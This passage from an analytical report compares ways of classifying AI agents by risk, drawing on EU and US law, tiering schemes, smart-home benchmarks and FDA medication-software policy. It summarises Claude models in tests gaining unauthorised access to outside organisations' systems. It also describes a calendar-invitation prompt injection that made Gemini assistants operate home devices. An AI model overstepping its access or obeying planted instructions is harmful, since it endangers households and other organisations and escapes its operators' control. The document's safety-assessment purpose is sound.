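The second condition concerns consequences directly. Permission to change set points in Case C would probably meet it, because a bad set point is a different hazard from a misleading summary.

Both tests assume that a change happens at a definite time. Nannini and colleagues argue that this assumption is the deepest problem in applying product law to agents, whose behaviour can change gradually without an update. They distinguish three situations. If an agent chooses from a documented list of tools, and the provider has tested and assessed this use, there is no substantial modification. If the model continues to learn from its users after release in ways that the provider did not assess, there may be a substantial modification. The hardest is what they call drift, in which the agent finds new ways to combine its tools,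 or in which its memory gradually changes what it does.

They recommend that providers save versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the behaviour they originally assessed, and investigate when the difference exceeds a threshold. Without such records, a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation in a model's output. They conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if the agents' drift is untraceable. They were describing the law as of April 2026, before the July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements.

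Drift matters less under the maximum rule, which depends on what an agent can do rather than what it usually does. If the assessor has already listed opening the door after reading an invitation as a possible action, the class stays the same when the agent starts doing it. This advantage disappears when the agent has a browser or a shell, because it can then drift into actions that nobody listed.

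EU law may not require anyone to carry out this procedure for a home assistant sold as software. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products, but Nannini and colleagues think such agents probably fall outside it. The Cyber Resilience Act can cover standalone software, but its requirements concern cybersecurity. For agents that are not high-risk, they find no EU law that requires anyone to check before sale that the agent will not injure people in normal use.

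### Where the procedure fails

The inventory is only as accurate as the assessor's knowledge of the agent's connections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, separate from the institute's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An inventory based on the tests' documentation would have left out the most important connection.

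The company then had trouble finding out which tests had been connected to the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access, but missed a group in which models also had access. One of the missed transcripts contained the fourth incident. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A household has no comparable way to search its connections, though it has far fewer of them.

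Assessors can reduce this problem by testing what an agent can reach as well as reading its settings. For example, they can check from the agent's own computer which devices and websites respond. This check would have revealed the internet connection in the four tests, but it would miss a connection that someone adds afterward.

Disagreements about what is credible are harder to resolve. In Case A, the lock alone is graded moderate because a violent intruder is unlikely to arrive just when the agent makes a mistake. A stricter assessor could call that coincidence credible and grade the lock high. The calendar would then not affect the class, and every smart lock that an agent can open would be in the top class. Both assessors could be competent, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

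Experts can also misjudge what is credible. UK AISI, which specialises in testing dangerous capabilities, did not anticipate that agents would use their internet access against real people. Before 2025, many companies would probably have dismissed the idea that a single unopened email could expose their data through an office assistant. A rule that counts a sequence as credible only once someone has demonstrated each step would settle many disputes, but it would always miss the first attack of a new kind.

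Providers also have a commercial reason to dismiss sequences, since each one they accept could raise the agent's class. Requiring them to record every sequence they reject, and why, would partly remedy this. After an accident, an investigator could then see whether the provider had missed the sequence that caused it or had known about it and judged it too unlikely.

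## Risk-tiering schemes written for AI agents

Since 2025, several groups have published schemes in which an assessor answers a fixed set of questions about an agent, which is quicker than listing everything the agent's tools allow.

The schemes differ in which factor most influences the result. In the TrustX framework, it is mainly the agent's access to systems and data. In a classification by the think tank interface, it is autonomy. In Singapore's government framework and a scoring formula for banks, it is closer to the possible consequences. None relies mainly on stated purpose, unlike the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses. All were written for organisations or courts, so none fits a household well.

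### Access: the TrustX framework

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, describe a questionnaire for organisations that build their own agents. The assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, which fall into three rough groups:

- **Actions:** what the agent may do, how many systems it can reach, whether it controls other agents, and whether its actions can be undone.
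- **Data:** how sensitive the data is, how it could leave the system, what the agent could infer by combining it, and how long the agent remembers it.
- **Supervision and scale:** how closely people oversee the agent, how much of the organisation its decisions affect, whether its actions set off further actions, and how many people a failure would reach.

For example, a read-only agent scores 1 for action authority, an agent that can create or modify content scores 2, and one with full authority to execute transactions scores 3.

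The assessor also chooses one of the five autonomy levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the agent's work, while an observer mostly watches.

| Tier | Rule | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
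| Medium | The highest score is 2 | Limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the user is only an observer | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

Liu and colleagues also average the scores and use 1.5 as the boundary between Low and Medium. But the average never changes the tier, because no agent can reach 1.5 without at least one score of 2, which already makes it Medium. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can move a "borderline" agent from Low to Medium, but it is unclear which agents are borderline.

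They tried the framework on seven typical kinds of agent, including coding assistants, shopping agents and physical systems such as autonomous vehicles. They chose the scores themselves, as illustrations, and did not assess specific products. Four kinds were rated High, three Medium and none Low.

### Autonomy: interface's five levels

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) takes its approach from UK law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car drives itself. An assessor considers how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can use. The assessor then chooses the level that best describes the agent, rather than adding up points.

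The levels are mainly a guide to who should pay for harm. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, so the user is largely liable. Developers begin to take on responsibility at levels 3 and 4 and bear more of it at level 5. Interface suggests that level 5 agents may justify strict liability, which does not require proof that anyone was careless. Level 4 agents might justify it too, unless built-in checks, such as approval for payments, reduce the risk enough. The think tank also recommends activity logs for agents and formal audits for the more autonomous ones, but it does not fully list the safety duties for each level.

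An assessor can estimate an agent's autonomy without knowing what each user will ask it to do. This is an advantage over rules based on particular uses, which Interface considers better suited to systems that work in a single domain. But an agent's level of autonomy may soon change. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capabilities and surroundings, so the same agent can run at several levels. For example, the level changes if a user gets tired of confirming every action and turns the confirmations off.

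### Consequence: Singapore's framework and a formula for banks

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital development, gives organisations separate factors for judging how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. The factors for impact include how much error the use case can tolerate, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. The factors for likelihood include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. Access to external systems is on both lists, because an agent can damage an outside system and can also pick up a prompt injection from one.

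IMDA lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and does not turn these factors into a score or tiers. It recommends giving agents the minimum access they need and requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

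Some companies in the agency's case studies have added their own tiers. Dayos, an automation company, classifies types of IT request instead of whole agents. It considers how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Without an engineer, its agent resolves simple requests, such as password resets, which make up 60% of tickets. For another 30%, which include fixing failed connections between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's solution. The agent may not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

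Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for financial institutions that scores tool access and reversibility explicitly:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

*I* is the greatest harm the agent could cause, from 1 to 10. *A* is its autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. *T* is the sum of the weights of its tools, up to a maximum of 20:

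| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 |

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in the middle tier, and the rest are in the lowest. Before deployment, a top-tier agent must pass tests for prompt injection and for extreme values in its tool settings. Its developers must also record at least 500 samples of its reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. A lowest-tier agent needs only a check on its outputs.

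### Adding scores and taking the worst one

Suppose an agent keeps a building's maintenance diary and can open the main gas valve, and the caretaker approves every action. On the TrustX scale, an assessor might give it 3 for action authority, 3 for reversibility, and 1 for each of the other ten dimensions, for an average of 1.33. Liu and colleagues calculated an average of 1.17 for a typical assistant that answers questions from documents. If an average below 1.5 were enough for the Low tier, both agents would be in it, even though the first could cause a gas explosion. Taking the worst score puts the agent with the valve in the High tier.

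With twelve dimensions, an agent can score 3 on two of them and still average less than 1.5. If the questionnaire had more questions on which the agent scored 1, the agent could have more scores of 3 and stay below that average.

The bank formula has a similar problem. An agent with the maximum impact of 10 and one tool, which makes irreversible changes, can fall in the lowest tier. If its actions go ahead after a delay unless a person stops them, its autonomy score is 2 and its total is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14. Six more tools that only read internal data would raise the total to 15.2 and move the agent to the middle tier, although they add little danger. Narayanan and Nagaraj limited the influence of tools so that a harmless indexing agent with 60 read-only tools would not get a high score, but the same limit means that a tool for irreversible changes adds only 2 points.

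Multiplying scores can also make a dangerous permission look less important. Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) describes a method that multiplies scores for criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact. Halving the autonomy score halves the total, however bad the worst outcome is. The method helps a company see which controls would reduce its score most, but it is less useful for deciding whether an agent could kill someone.

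Taking the worst score has its own drawback, because each extra dimension makes an agent more likely to land in the top tier. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve dimensions, it would have a 72% chance of being rated High. Real scores tend to rise together, which would lower that figure, but the framework still puts a question-answering agent with access to regulated data in the same tier as a surgical robot.

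Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too strict and could discourage useful products. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards. This argument is good for properties that could lead to injury but weaker for long-term memory, which scores 3 whatever the agent remembers. An assessor who cares mainly about physical safety could take the worst score from only the dimensions that affect it.

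### Case A under each scheme

Suppose the assistant in the same household has the same five tools (email, calendar, front-door lock, heating and oven) but also remembers the family's habits from month to month. It announces each action in an app and goes ahead a minute later unless someone cancels.

| Scheme | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | High | Several scores of 3, including long-term memory and access to other companies' devices |
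| Interface | Probably level 4 of 5 | The assistant handles many kinds of task and decides how to do them, but with a fixed set of tools |
| IMDA | No tier, but a person should approve use of the lock and the oven | A mistake could cause severe or irreversible harm |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Middle tier, with 18.4 points out of 38 | The family's chance to cancel keeps the autonomy score at 2 |

TrustX gives the same result as the maximum rule, but mostly for other reasons. If the family disconnected the lock, the heating and the oven, the assistant would still be rated High because of its memory. The framework also has no dimension for how badly someone could be hurt. A fire that killed the whole family would score 1 for the number of people affected, the same as a mistake that inconvenienced one user.

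Disconnecting the oven would probably not change the interface level either, since the assistant would be about as general and autonomous as before. Level 4 is mainly a signal to a court that the developer should bear more of the responsibility. The developer could not learn from it that the oven is the most dangerous connection.

In the bank formula, the result depends heavily on supervision, even though the oven could start the same fire with or without it. The impact score is 10 if the assessor counts a fatal fire, although the definition mentions only financial and operational harm. The five tools score 16 in total if the assessor treats calendar and heating changes as reversible and lock and oven actions as irreversible. If the family had to approve every action, the assistant's total would be 12.4, in the lowest tier. If they stopped checking routine actions, its autonomy score would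 be 4 and its total would be 30.4, in the top tier.

IMDA's approach is the most practical for the maker because it considers individual actions. With tiers like those at Dayos, the assistant could change the calendar freely and adjust the heating with approval, but it could not use the oven. The lock is harder to place because on its own it might need only approval, but an assessor who scored each action separately could miss the danger of an invitation that tells the assistant to open the door. The agency recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. It could show that text from a stranger's invitation can lead to a command to the lock.

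### Autonomy as a stand-in for harm

Ranking agents by autonomy alone can put the less dangerous agent in the higher risk class. An agent that makes playlists without supervision would rank above one that recommends insulin doses, because the user must confirm each dose. Yet the playlist agent can at worst pick a bad song, while the insulin agent could recommend a fatal overdose.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It has a lot of autonomy but can affect very little. They treat autonomy and the ability to act as separate things to govern, so their autonomy levels were not meant to measure harm by themselves.

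Schemes that use autonomy as one of several inputs can also misclassify the two agents. The TrustX rules rate the playlist maker High because its user is only an observer. The bank formula gives the insulin adviser an impact of 5 because it makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. With an autonomy score of 1 and one tool that reads internal data, the adviser gets 3.2 points. The playlist maker gets a higher score, 4.0, with an impact of 1, an autonomy score of 5 and one tool that makes reversible changes. Both are in the lowest tier.

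The best reply to this objection is that autonomy leaves people less time to prevent harm. IMDA warns that agents can act too quickly for oversight to stop an unauthorised action before it causes harm. A bad recommendation has no physical effect until the user acts on it, whereas an autonomous insulin pump could deliver the wrong dose before the user noticed. Autonomy also bears on Interface's question about liability, since courts want to know who could have prevented the harm.

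Autonomy makes harm more likely because people have less time to intervene, but it does not necessarily make the harm severe. A music agent may play a bad song before anyone can stop it, for example, without putting anyone in danger. A scheme can account for both likelihood and severity by grading severity separately from autonomy, as MIL-STD-882E does with its severity and control categories. Even a fully autonomous agent then stays out of the high classes if its failures are harmless.

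Supervision may also be weaker than an autonomy score suggests. IMDA notes that people who must continuously approve an agent's actions can tire of alerts and trust the agent too much. A user who has confirmed a hundred correct insulin doses may not check the next one carefully, although the adviser would still have the lowest autonomy score.

### How well the schemes have been tested

None of the four publications reports a study in which independent assessors scored the same agents, or compares its classifications with real incidents. The evidence mostly shows that people can apply the schemes, and there is little evidence on whether the resulting classifications are correct.

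Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their questions differently, which could change an agent's risk tier. For example, they describe commerce agents as executing purchases and payments, but give them 1 for action authority, the score for a read-only or advisory agent. Another assessor could reasonably choose 3, which alone would move commerce agents from Medium to High.

Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented bank agents. When one agent failed its test, their software correctly blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly. The simulation also tested a way to detect changes in the agents' reasoning. It did not test whether top-tier agents cause more harm than bottom-tier ones, because the researchers had assigned the impact scores themselves.

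The Singapore framework draws the most on actual deployments. IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies and included case studies. In one, Dayos reports that its agent replaced an older ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. Those results show that the framework's tiers are workable, but a safety assessor would also want the agent's error rate in each tier. The think tank Interface offers a conceptual proposal and says that how to measure an agent's autonomy reliably is still an open research question.

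A basic test would have several assessors independently score the same 20 agents. If they often chose different tiers, the questions would need to be clearer. Agreement would not show that the tiers were right, however, since every assessor could correctly follow the TrustX rubric and give a fatal house fire a 1 for the number of people affected.

Researchers could also score agents from past incidents using only what was known before each incident. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test would be a useful example, because the agents' TrustX score for system reach could be 1 or 3 depending on whether the assessor checked their internet access.

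## Home assistants that control locks, heating and appliances

Research provides direct evidence of how the home assistant in Case A could fail. Some researchers have made a commercial assistant operate household devices by sending a calendar invitation, and others have measured how often language models mishandle household requests. These findings matter mostly for the consequence rule.

### How an assistant reaches a lock or an oven

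An assistant usually sends commands to a hub in the home or to the device maker's servers, which pass them on to the device. Many devices follow Matter, an industry standard for how smart devices communicate and operate, so one assistant can control products from several makers. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang et al., 2025) presents a simulated home built on this standard. Its devices accept some commands only in a certain order. For example, an air conditioner must be on before the assistant can change its fan speed. Such rules block commands a device cannot carry out, but an oven can still accept a valid command to heat up when nobody is home.

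Developers decide how much of the home an agent can reach. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent connected to Home Assistant, a widely used hub. The hub has a limited interface meant for language models, but the researchers chose a broader one because they wanted to simulate a privileged user's access and the limited version excluded all administrative tasks. They left critical devices out of their test home to reduce the risk, but a family that buys an assistant to run its lock and oven would connect those devices.

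When an agent schedules commands, the simulator, like real platforms, confirms that it has registered the schedule but does not check in advance whether the commands will work. If one later fails, the simulator does not notify the agent. An assistant could therefore promise that the heating will come on at five in the morning and never learn that it stayed off.

### Household actions that can injure someone

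| Action | Possible injury | People most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | An intruder attacks someone, or a small child wanders into the road | People asleep, toddlers, people with dementia |
| Turning off heating or cooling | Hypothermia or heatstroke | Infants and frail older people |
| Starting an oven | Burns or a house fire | Anyone in the building |
| Silencing an alarm | People sleep through smoke or carbon monoxide | Anyone asleep |

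Silencing an alarm is different from the other actions because it removes a protection, so it causes no injury unless there is also a fire or a gas leak.

*A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) ranks household actions by risk, from ordinary questions, through routine controls such as lighting and air conditioning, to camera analysis, door locks and high-risk alerts. The assistant can carry out low-risk actions automatically but needs stronger confirmation as the risk rises. This is a sensible default for healthy adults, but grouping air conditioning with lighting would be a mistake in a home where someone depends on cooling to survive a heatwave.

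### The calendar invitation attack

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three assistants based on Google's Gemini models. They sent their own accounts calendar invitations, emails and shared documents containing planted instructions. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the planted text along with the genuine entries and acted on it. An attacker would need only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address, if the victim's settings allow the invitation onto the calendar.

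Most of the harm in the study's 14 scenarios is digital, such as deleted appointments or video of the user streamed without permission. In three scenarios the assistant operated home devices, turning on lights, starting a boiler and opening windows. Google had tried to prevent an attack from spreading between its specialised agents by stopping them from calling one another. But the calendar agent's output still went to a central model, which could call the agent that controlled the home.

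Nassi and colleagues scored each threat with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact score is the highest of its four grades for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. They combined this with a likelihood score and rated 73% of the threats high to critical.

That percentage is a poor guide to how many of the threats could injure someone. The open window got the highest impact grade because a person outside could photograph the user. Its safety grade was one step lower, because a burglar might climb in. The boiler and the lights got a moderate safety grade, which seems reasonable for most homes but does not account for who lives there.

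The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded that June with a list of new defences, including software that detects injected instructions, stricter handling of links, and more user confirmations for sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google described the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on a product already in use.

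The study gives assessors good reason to treat this chain of events as credible in Case A. It does not show how often such an attack would succeed against an assistant sold in December 2026, because Google has since added defences and replaced the models involved.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An assistant can also endanger someone by misunderstanding an ordinary request. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on commands for simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Some commands named a device or function that did not exist, and the model was supposed to report an error. GPT-4o never responded correctly to requests that contained several commands, all of them impossible. Its success rate on these requests rose to 62% with four worked examples in its prompt.

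Seo and colleagues tested 18 models on 600 tasks, half of them impossible. In one failure, a user asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that the kitchen did not have. The model turned on the living room heat pump instead of explaining the problem.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices, including locks, ovens and water heaters. An agent fails a device-control task if it changes a device it should have left alone. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 85% of tasks overall.

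| Benchmark | Type of request | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Several commands, all impossible | 79% |
| Li and colleagues | Several commands, some impossible | 38% |
| Seo and colleagues | Explicit command that is impossible | 92% |
| Seo and colleagues | Indirect request that is impossible | 56% |
| *SMH-Bench* | Ambiguous request | 92% |
| *SMH-Bench* | Rule for a later time or event | 71% |

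At the rate in the table, a family that made five ambiguous requests a day would see a failure about every two and a half days. Most failures would be harmless. In these success rates, a mistake with a light counts the same as a mistake with a lock, so the rates are better evidence of how often an assistant makes mistakes than of how often it endangers anyone.

Scheduling errors are particularly worrying for ovens and heating, which people often set in advance. In more than 40% of the successful episodes with explicit commands, the models that Seo and colleagues examined made an invalid call and corrected it after an error message, but a schedule gives no such message. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to review its own schedules, it fixed at most 18.5% of its failures on tasks triggered by an event, such as a dishwasher finishing, and none on tasks that required coordinating two devices.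 When it received immediate error messages for failed commands, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases.

Assistants also take actions that nobody requested. *PEC-Home* (2026) tested commands that users gradually shorten as they come to expect the assistant to understand them. No model could reliably work out the intended action from the short version alone, and some models performed the right action but added others. In *AdaHome* (2026), which used 90 commands, an older assistant designed for small local models had a false positive rate of 37.8% because it read too much into explicit instructions and switched on devices unnecessarily.

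These models are all out of date now, and the best current ones would probably do better, but a home assistant may not use the best model. GPT-5.1 took more than 100 seconds on some of the harder tasks in *SimuHome*, which is too long to wait for a light to turn on, so makers have a reason to choose a faster, weaker model. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model tested in *SMH-Bench*, succeeded on only 21% of the scheduling tasks when it had to look up the state of the home itself.

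### Unsafe conditions and unsafe requests

An assistant with access to an alarm might have to judge whether the alarm is real. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill, noticing when something in a home is wrong. Its 4,400 samples, half normal and half abnormal, are either snapshots of 62 devices or sequences of events. The abnormal samples include a door left unlocked while the user is away and a tap left running.

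On the snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro caught 85% of the problems but raised a false alarm on 30% of the normal samples. GPT-5 raised false alarms on only 5.5% of the normal samples but missed 31% of the problems. On the sequences, which were harder, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the problems but flagged 78% of the normal samples, while GPT-5 missed about half of the problems.

Many of these problems are faults or wasted energy rather than dangers. GPT-5 also wrote part of the data, and a smoke detector has its own sensor, so it can detect smoke without a language model. Still, the results are a good reason not to let an assistant silence an alarm when it detects no problem.

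There is less evidence about requests that are dangerous in themselves. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 750 household tasks in which the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous ones, such as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. The agents used older models and planned actions for simulated robots, so the figure may not apply to a current assistant that controls an oven through software.

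Two newer benchmarks test for subtler mistakes. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) has 91 hazardous scenes for robots, each with three instructions that hide the harmful request or give it an everyday reason. A judge uses the simulator's state to decide whether harm occurred, so the benchmark measures consequences as well as refusals. *PromptShield Home* (2026) tests whether an assistant acts on speech meant for someone else. Some of its 19 scenarios come in pairs that differ in one important detail, such as whether someone has fallen or is doing a yoga pose.

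### Reports from users

None of these tests could have recorded an accident in an ordinary household, because the researchers used simulators, prepared scenes or their own devices. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for people's own descriptions of harm. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI. One of their 47 subcategories covers malfunctions of smart devices and robots.

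The subcategory suggests that such malfunctions are common enough for people to complain about, but the posts are not verified injury reports. In a manual check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the model had selected were not about AI harm. The researchers also included fears about AI, not just actual events. Calculating an injury rate for home assistants would require hospital or fire service records that show whether an assistant gave the command.

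### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity rules for connected products and software. Unlike the AI Act, it names home assistants directly. Item 16 of its list of "important" products is "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", and item 17 covers products such as smart door locks, baby monitors and alarm systems.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), adopted on 28 November 2025 and in force since 21 December, describes each category in more detail. As worded in Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), item 16 covers assistants that communicate over the public internet, process requests in natural language, and use them to provide access to other services or control connected devices in homes. A standalone assistant can qualify without a smart speaker. Case A fits this description well.

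This scheme is function-based because a product's class depends on its "core functionality". Being able to do what a listed product does is not enough to put a product in that category. The European Commission gives the example of a smartphone, which contains an operating system and may contain a password manager. Both are listed categories, but a smartphone generally belongs to neither because its core functionality is different.

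By the same reasoning, an agent sold for office work would probably stay outside item 16 even if a family connected it to the same front-door lock as the assistant in Case A. It might still be an important product if it were built into a web browser, because the category for web browsers includes those with a built-in AI agent.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets a stricter conformity assessment for products it classes as "important". Makers of ordinary connected products can certify them without an outside body, according to *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Home assistants and smart locks are in class I, the lower of two classes of important products. Under Article 32, their makers can avoid an outside assessment only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent.

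Most of this does not apply yet. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, makers have had to report vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but the Act does not apply in full until 11 December 2027.

Physical harm is part of the reason for the list. In a summary of the Act, the European Parliament explains that important consumer products perform a function that could seriously damage users' health, security or safety, and gives locks, baby monitors, alarms, connected toys and wearable health technology as examples. Because legislators considered harm when they wrote the list, makers only have to compare an assistant with the list's descriptions to classify it, without working out how badly it could injure someone.

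The classifications therefore do not closely match the severity of a possible failure. CMS puts a connected coffee machine in the ordinary class, and a connected oven would probably be there too. In Case A, the assistant and the lock would be important products, while the oven, which could start a fatal fire, would not.

The Act also covers only some of the ways an assistant can fail. All makers must assess cybersecurity risks, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use, and these risks clearly include an attack through a calendar invitation. An assistant that misunderstands a request and turns on the wrong heater has no security flaw, so the Act would probably do little to prevent that mistake.

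### Case A under both rules

The assistant in Case A is not safety-critical under the function rule, because its maker sells it to save time and does not claim that it protects anyone. The Commission's draft guidelines could still make it high-risk under the AI Act because of unrelated uses such as recruitment, and the Cyber Resilience Act treats it as an important product for cybersecurity. Neither classification means that its maker intends it to prevent injuries.

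Under the consequence rule, the assistant is safety-critical because it controls the oven and has access to both the calendar and the lock. The benchmarks and the Google study make dangerous failures in both cases more plausible, although none of them recorded a real fire or break-in.

A new resident would not change this result while the oven and the lock are connected. The effect of a new resident is easier to see if the family disconnects both and keeps only the calendar and a heat pump that cools the home in summer.

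| Situation, with only the calendar and cooling connected | Function rule | Consequence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | Not safety-critical | Not safety-critical, because they would be uncomfortable but could open a window or leave |
| A frail resident during a heatwave | Not safety-critical | Safety-critical, because heatstroke could kill the resident |
| An infant during a heatwave | Not safety-critical | Safety-critical, because the infant cannot leave or ask for help |
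| Healthy adults, but the maker advertises protection from dangerous heat | Safety-critical | Not safety-critical |

When the frail resident or the infant moves in, only the consequence result changes. The software, its permissions, the maker's adverts and the mistake of turning off the cooling all stay the same. In the last row, only the function result changes, because the maker now claims that the product reduces a health risk.

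A company that sells home assistants to a million customers can be almost certain that some are frail and some have infants, even though it cannot know who lives in each home. Under ISO/IEC's guide, designers should already be planning for vulnerable consumers. The company could therefore assume from the start that each home has a vulnerable resident, and treat any assistant that controls cooling as safety-critical.

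The maker's assumption would put many assistants in the top class even for homes where the worst likely result of a failure is a bad night's sleep, and every buyer would pay the extra cost. Classifying each household separately would be more accurate, but the class could become outdated when someone new moved in. For heating and cooling, the maker's assumption seems safer because a heatwave may arrive before anyone has updated the household's class.

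## Medication reminders and health assistants

Unlike the home assistant in Case A, which can start a fire without anyone touching the oven, the medication reminder in Case B can cause harm only through its user, who decides whether to swallow another tablet. Under US law, the maker's intended use determines whether such software is a medical device. The regulator then considers the possible harm from a failure when deciding whether to enforce the device rules, and it does not enforce them for simple reminders.

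### When software is a medical device in the US

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting how the body works, unless Congress has excluded that kind of software. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains how the agency applies this definition. For example, an app that switches on a light is not a device if its maker sells it for general lighting, but it may become one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

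In the US, as in the EU, evidence of a product's intended use includes labels, adverts and the maker's own statements. US rules also count the circumstances of a sale, for example if a company knows that people are offering and using its product for a purpose it never advertised. This could matter for a general-purpose agent whose provider can see that thousands of customers use it to keep medicine schedules.

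FDA does not treat a phone maker as a device manufacturer just because the phone can run medical apps. Another company writes each of those apps and is responsible for it. The provider of a general-purpose agent might compare its agent to a phone, but when the agent tells someone to skip a dose, there is no separate app maker.

### Which reminders FDA leaves alone

The FDA classifies individual functions rather than whole products, and focuses on those that could endanger a patient if they did not work as intended. For many other functions it uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the requirements even if the software is legally a device.

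| Function offered to a patient | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Recording when the patient took a medicine, without recommending changes | Not a device |
| Reminders that the patient sets up, or prompts for a fixed dosing schedule | No enforcement |
| A report on interactions between the patient's medicines | No enforcement |
| A symptom checklist that lists possible conditions and says when to consult a professional | No enforcement |
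| A diagnosis or treatment recommendation for that particular patient | Active regulation |
| Control of an insulin pump | Active regulation |

Medication reminders have their own product code, which covers alerts for "pre-determined medication dosing schedules". The first boundary is whether the schedule is pre-determined. FDA does not actively regulate a reminder that repeats the prescribed times, but it does regulate software that works out a new dose for a particular patient. On an undated page, FDA describes the test as whether software helps people manage a condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions".

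The boundary for symptoms is less obvious. Suppose the user in Case B tells the assistant she feels dizzy. A list of common causes and advice to call a doctor would resemble the checklist that FDA leaves alone. If the assistant instead tells her that her dose is too high and to skip tonight's tablet, it has given a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation.

The maker of a fixed questionnaire can stay on one side of this line by choosing the questions and answers in advance, but a language model can produce a single sentence that crosses it, whatever its maker intended. A provider that wants to rely on enforcement discretion therefore needs to limit what the agent may tell patients, as well as advertise it carefully.

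The policy is not binding and FDA could change it. In May 2026, FDA's web page on the policy, *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, still described the 2022 text as the latest revision.

### The January 2026 guidance

FDA replaced two related guidance documents on 6 January 2026. Neither gives much help to an assistant that advises patients about their medicines.

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. Such a product can track sleep or diet, and its maker can claim that healthy habits may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. Under certain conditions, it can also estimate blood pressure with a non-invasive sensor. The policy excludes products whose output is meant to be used for treatment decisions, and FDA gives medication dosing as an example. An assistant that reads a blood pressure trend from a watch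 and suggests skipping a blood pressure tablet would therefore fall outside the policy, even if the watch that displays the trend qualified.

A reminder to take an anticoagulant probably does not qualify as general wellness, because it helps manage a disease. It has to rely on the older software policy.

The other document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains when software that supports medical decisions is not a device. The software must meet four criteria:

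- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations independently.

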